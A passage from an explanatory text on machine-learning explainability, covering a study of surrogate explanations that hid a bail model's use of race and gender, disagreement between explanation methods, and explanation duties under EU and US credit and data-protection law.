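### Explanations that hide what people object to

*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) tested whether a high-fidelity surrogate could make people trust a system they would reject if they saw how it worked. The system predicted whether US defendants would flee or reoffend if released on bail. The data covered about 32,000 defendants, with 37 facts about each.

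Lakkaraju and Bastani first asked 47 law students which facts such a system should use. The students most wanted it to ignore race and gender, and to consider previous time in jail and failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a system that used race and gender and ignored the other two facts. It consisted of if-then rules, so people could read it, and it was right in 83 per cent of test cases.

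They also built three surrogates, again as if-then rules. Each of 41 students saw either the system's own rules or one of the surrogates, along with its fidelity, and said whether they would trust the system enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and failures to appear | Students who trusted the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system's own rules | 100% | Yes | No | 9.1% |
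| Surrogate 1 | 97.3% | No | No | 70% |
| Surrogate 2 | 98.9% | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Surrogate 3 | 98.2% | No | Yes | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are imprecise, but the gap between roughly 10 per cent and 70 per cent or more is too large to be due to chance. The students' written comments also suggest that they decided mainly by whether race and gender appeared in the explanations. A warning that the explanations described correlations rather than causes did not prevent this.

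A surrogate can leave out race and still match the system if other facts carry nearly the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an acceptable-looking surrogate exists whose disagreement with the system is at most:

L + 2ε_R + ε_A

- L is how often the best unrestricted surrogate disagrees with the system.
- ε_R is how often the best model that looks acceptable, with no objectionable inputs, disagrees with the system.
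- ε_A is the extra disagreement that comes from requiring a surrogate of that second model to look acceptable too.

If these are 1, 2 and 1 per cent, someone could hide the objectionable inputs and still report a fidelity of at least 94 per cent.

Lakkaraju and Bastani designed two of their surrogates to mislead, which most people who explain networks do not do. A method that selected only for fidelity would have picked surrogate 2, the one that mentions everything. But surrogate 2's fidelity was only 0.7 percentage points higher than surrogate 3's, a difference of about 56 of the roughly 8,000 test cases. A slight preference for shorter rules could outweigh that difference, so a method not designed to mislead could still produce a misleading surrogate.

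In a small follow-up, six other students could explore different explanations, such as by asking how the system treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the system. Being able to investigate a suspicion may therefore help more than reading a single fixed explanation, although six people are too few to be sure.

The study measured trust in a whole system, not whether people notice when an individual decision is wrong. Suh and colleagues found that few researchers test explanations on people, so there is little evidence on whether people notice such errors.

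### When explanation methods disagree

Two sound methods can give different explanations of the same output. The applicant in the toy loan network example has a steady job, no missed payments and a guarantor. LIME gave the guarantor a weight of 0.45 and the other two facts 0.28 each. A simpler method changes one fact at a time and records how far the score falls. Each change lowers the score from 0.98 to 0.73, so by this method all three facts are equally important.

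Neither method is wrong. LIME averages over cases in which several facts change at once, and the guarantor matters more in those cases because having one is enough for approval without the other two facts. The simpler method uses only the cases closest to the applicant's. Neither set of weights directly shows that she would still have got the loan if any one of the three facts had been different.

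*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six post-hoc explanation methods on eight models and four real data sets, and found that they often disagreed. In interviews, 84 per cent of practitioners said they had met such disagreements in their daily work, and they had no principled way of resolving them. Someone who has to defend a decision could therefore run several methods and present whichever explanation looks best.

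*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree more often. The choice of method would then matter less, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. Retraining also cannot help explain decisions an existing network has already made. The paper treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks, an approach that suits the auditor better than the loan officer.

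### Misplaced trust in readable models

People can misplace their trust even in a readable model. Nearly all the students in Lakkaraju and Bastani's study who read the system's own rules rejected it, which seems to favour readable models. But Surrogate 3 is also a short set of rules, and a court could use it to make bail decisions directly. The students who saw it would probably have approved of this, since it mentions the facts they wanted and none they objected to, yet it would classify 98.2 per cent of defendants exactly as the rejected system does.

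Whether their trust would be misplaced depends on why using race is wrong. Surrogate 3 is better if the objection is to treating race as a reason, but hardly any better if the objection is to the effects on different groups. People who check a model by looking for forbidden words would miss this. Lakkaraju and Bastani note that a postcode, for example, can reveal a person's race.

A readable model still has the advantage that a defendant's lawyer can point to the exact rule that decided the case and argue against it. If the lawyer has only a surrogate's rule to argue against, that rule may have played no part in the decision.

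### The EU right to an explanation

A clinical trial of the kind London recommends can show that a system is accurate, but not why it refused a particular applicant. Several laws are meant to ensure that applicants can find out, and the EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is an important ruling in this area.

A mobile phone operator refused a customer in Austria a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant, fully automated decisions. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. The explanation she received therefore contradicted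 the decision, as the bank's rules do in 80 of the 1,000 loan cases.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the company should disclose much more, including the formula, her value for each factor and the intervals within which different data count the same. The expert also wanted the company to give her a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

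The EU Court of Justice held that the explanation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" and must be concise and easy to understand. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step fails the second requirement, so perfect fidelity is not enough. A list like Lal and Mithal's 12,802 rules would be no use to this customer. A company also cannot avoid the duty to explain by saying its system is complicated.

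The judges did not discuss surrogates or set a minimum fidelity. On a natural reading of their ruling, though, the bank's rules would fail as an explanation in the 80 cases where they contradict the network. They would probably also fail wherever the network refused someone for a reason other than the one the rules give, because they would describe a procedure that was not used.

Companies can still use opaque networks. The EU Court of Justice suggested that it could be enough to tell customers how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. A company can produce this kind of counterfactual explanation for any trained network. The ruling therefore does not favour explainable-by-design methods over post-hoc ones, although it requires the explanation to be both readable and faithful to the system.

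The judges also did not require that customers be able to verify the explanation themselves. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. In such cases, an official may be the only outsider who can check whether the explanation is true.

### The EU AI Act

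The AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires developers to design these systems so that the organisations using them can "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions for use must be "concise, complete, correct and clear".

The Article requires readability and correct instructions, but it sets no standard for how closely an explanation of an output must match the system. It requires only enough transparency to interpret the output, so a developer could argue that an opaque network with a good post-hoc tool meets it, even though the reference to design might seem to favour explainable-by-design methods.

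Article 13 does not apply yet. It was due to cover credit scoring from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the date is now 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the postponement mainly to delays in producing technical standards and in setting up the national authorities that have to enforce the rules.

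*Article 86* of the EU AI Act, which the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk publishes in its amended form, lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when an organisation uses the output of a listed high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects someone, and that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

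Unlike the GDPR right, this one also covers decisions a human makes with the system's help. It is narrower in other ways, because it covers only certain high-risk systems and applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. An article from the research programme AlgoSoc argues that these restrictions may limit the right's practical effect.

The text requires readability but does not specify fidelity or methods. Article 86 requires the "main elements" of a decision, so an explanation can be incomplete, but that does not mean it can be false. Judges may interpret "meaningful" as they did under the GDPR, to cover both how easy the information is to understand and how valuable it is. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, takes a similar view in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It says explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively,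 which they could hardly do with the wrong reasons.

It is doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* sets out, it has formally applied since 2 August 2026, when most of the Act took effect, because the amending regulation did not postpone it. But the rules that determine which listed systems count as high-risk start only in December 2027. A transitional rule also exempts systems already on the market by then, unless their design later changes significantly. Taken literally, that exempts every credit-scoring system now in use, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030.

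### US credit rules and financial supervisors

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, has warned lenders that they must give "specific and accurate reasons" even when they use complex AI, according to *Explaining the unexplainable*, an opinion piece in InvestmentNews. The duty to be specific comes from the statute, so it does not depend on the regulator's guidance.

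The requirement that reasons be "accurate" is close to what the EU judges meant by "actually applied". A lender that takes its reasons from a surrogate risks giving inaccurate ones whenever the surrogate and the network produce the same refusal in different ways. The reasons must also be "specific", which requires them to be readable, because a list of every input would not tell the applicant what counted against her. As reported, the standard applies to the reasons themselves, and the lender may choose how to find them.

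Financial supervisors also want to know whether a bank understands its own models well enough to manage the risks, even if no customer complains. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) wrote *Managing explanations* for the Financial Stability Institute, a part of the Bank for International Settlements that works with supervisors around the world. The paper defines explainability as "the extent to which a model's output can be explained to a human". This definition describes readability, and both post-hoc and explainable-by-design methods could satisfy it. It does not specify how closely the explanation must match the model.

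The paper discusses a tradeoff between performance and explainability. Global Relay's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative* reports that regulators are most concerned about AI that deals with clients or performs core functions such as deciding whom to insure or lend to. It adds that regulators may need to compromise so that financial institutions can keep adopting AI. This resembles the view that the choice should depend on the task, except that both the supervisor and the developer would have a say in it.

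FINMA, which supervises Swiss banks, made explainability one of the main points for banks to consider in its December 2024 guidance, according to cdbf.ch's *Explainability of an AI system*. The commentary describes explainability as being able to say how a system works and why it produced its result. A surrogate that copies a model's outputs for the wrong reasons would explain neither how the model works nor why it produced its result.

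| Source of the duty | Readability | Fidelity or faithfulness | Preference between post-hoc and explainable by design | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as the EU Court of Justice reads it | Required | Required: the procedure "actually applied" | None | In force |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Required, for organisations that use the system | Instructions must be correct | None, although it refers to design | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
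| AI Act, Article 86 | Required | Not mentioned | None | Formally applies, with doubtful practical effect |
| US rules on refusing credit | Specific reasons required | Accurate reasons required | None | The statute is in force |
| Financial Stability Institute paper | Part of its definition | Not part of its definition | None in its definition | Not binding |

None of these texts sets a fidelity score that an explanation has to reach. A score would fit the GDPR and US duties poorly, because both concern the reasons for a single decision, while fidelity is an average over many. Rudin demands readable models for high-stakes decisions, which is more than any of these texts requires.

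### Explaining an opaque network's decisions one at a time

A bank with an opaque network could keep its rules as a rough overview and use the network to explain individual refusals. Suppose the network refuses an applicant who earns £34,000, although the rules would approve her. The bank tries changes to her record and finds that the network would have approved her with an income of £38,000, or without a £2,000 card debt. Both statements are exactly true of the network. She can pay off the debt and apply again, or tell the bank if she has already paid it.

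Neither statement shows that the network is right to count a £2,000 debt so heavily. To judge that, the loan officer still needs evidence about how often people with such debts fail to repay. The bank also has to choose which changes to mention. Dozens may be possible, and it could pick one that sounds reasonable and leave out another that would embarrass it, much as it could choose between explanation methods that disagree.

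The auditor can use the same technique on every record at once. Changing only the race in each record of the bail data and rerunning the system would have changed some decisions, whichever surrogate the students had seen. This works only if the auditor suspects the right input and the network receives it directly. A network that used postcodes instead of race would pass the test. The auditor would then have to compare the decisions for different racial groups, which requires the outputs and some record of race but no explanation. If the groups fare differently, an approximate explanation can help by suggesting which inputs to test first.
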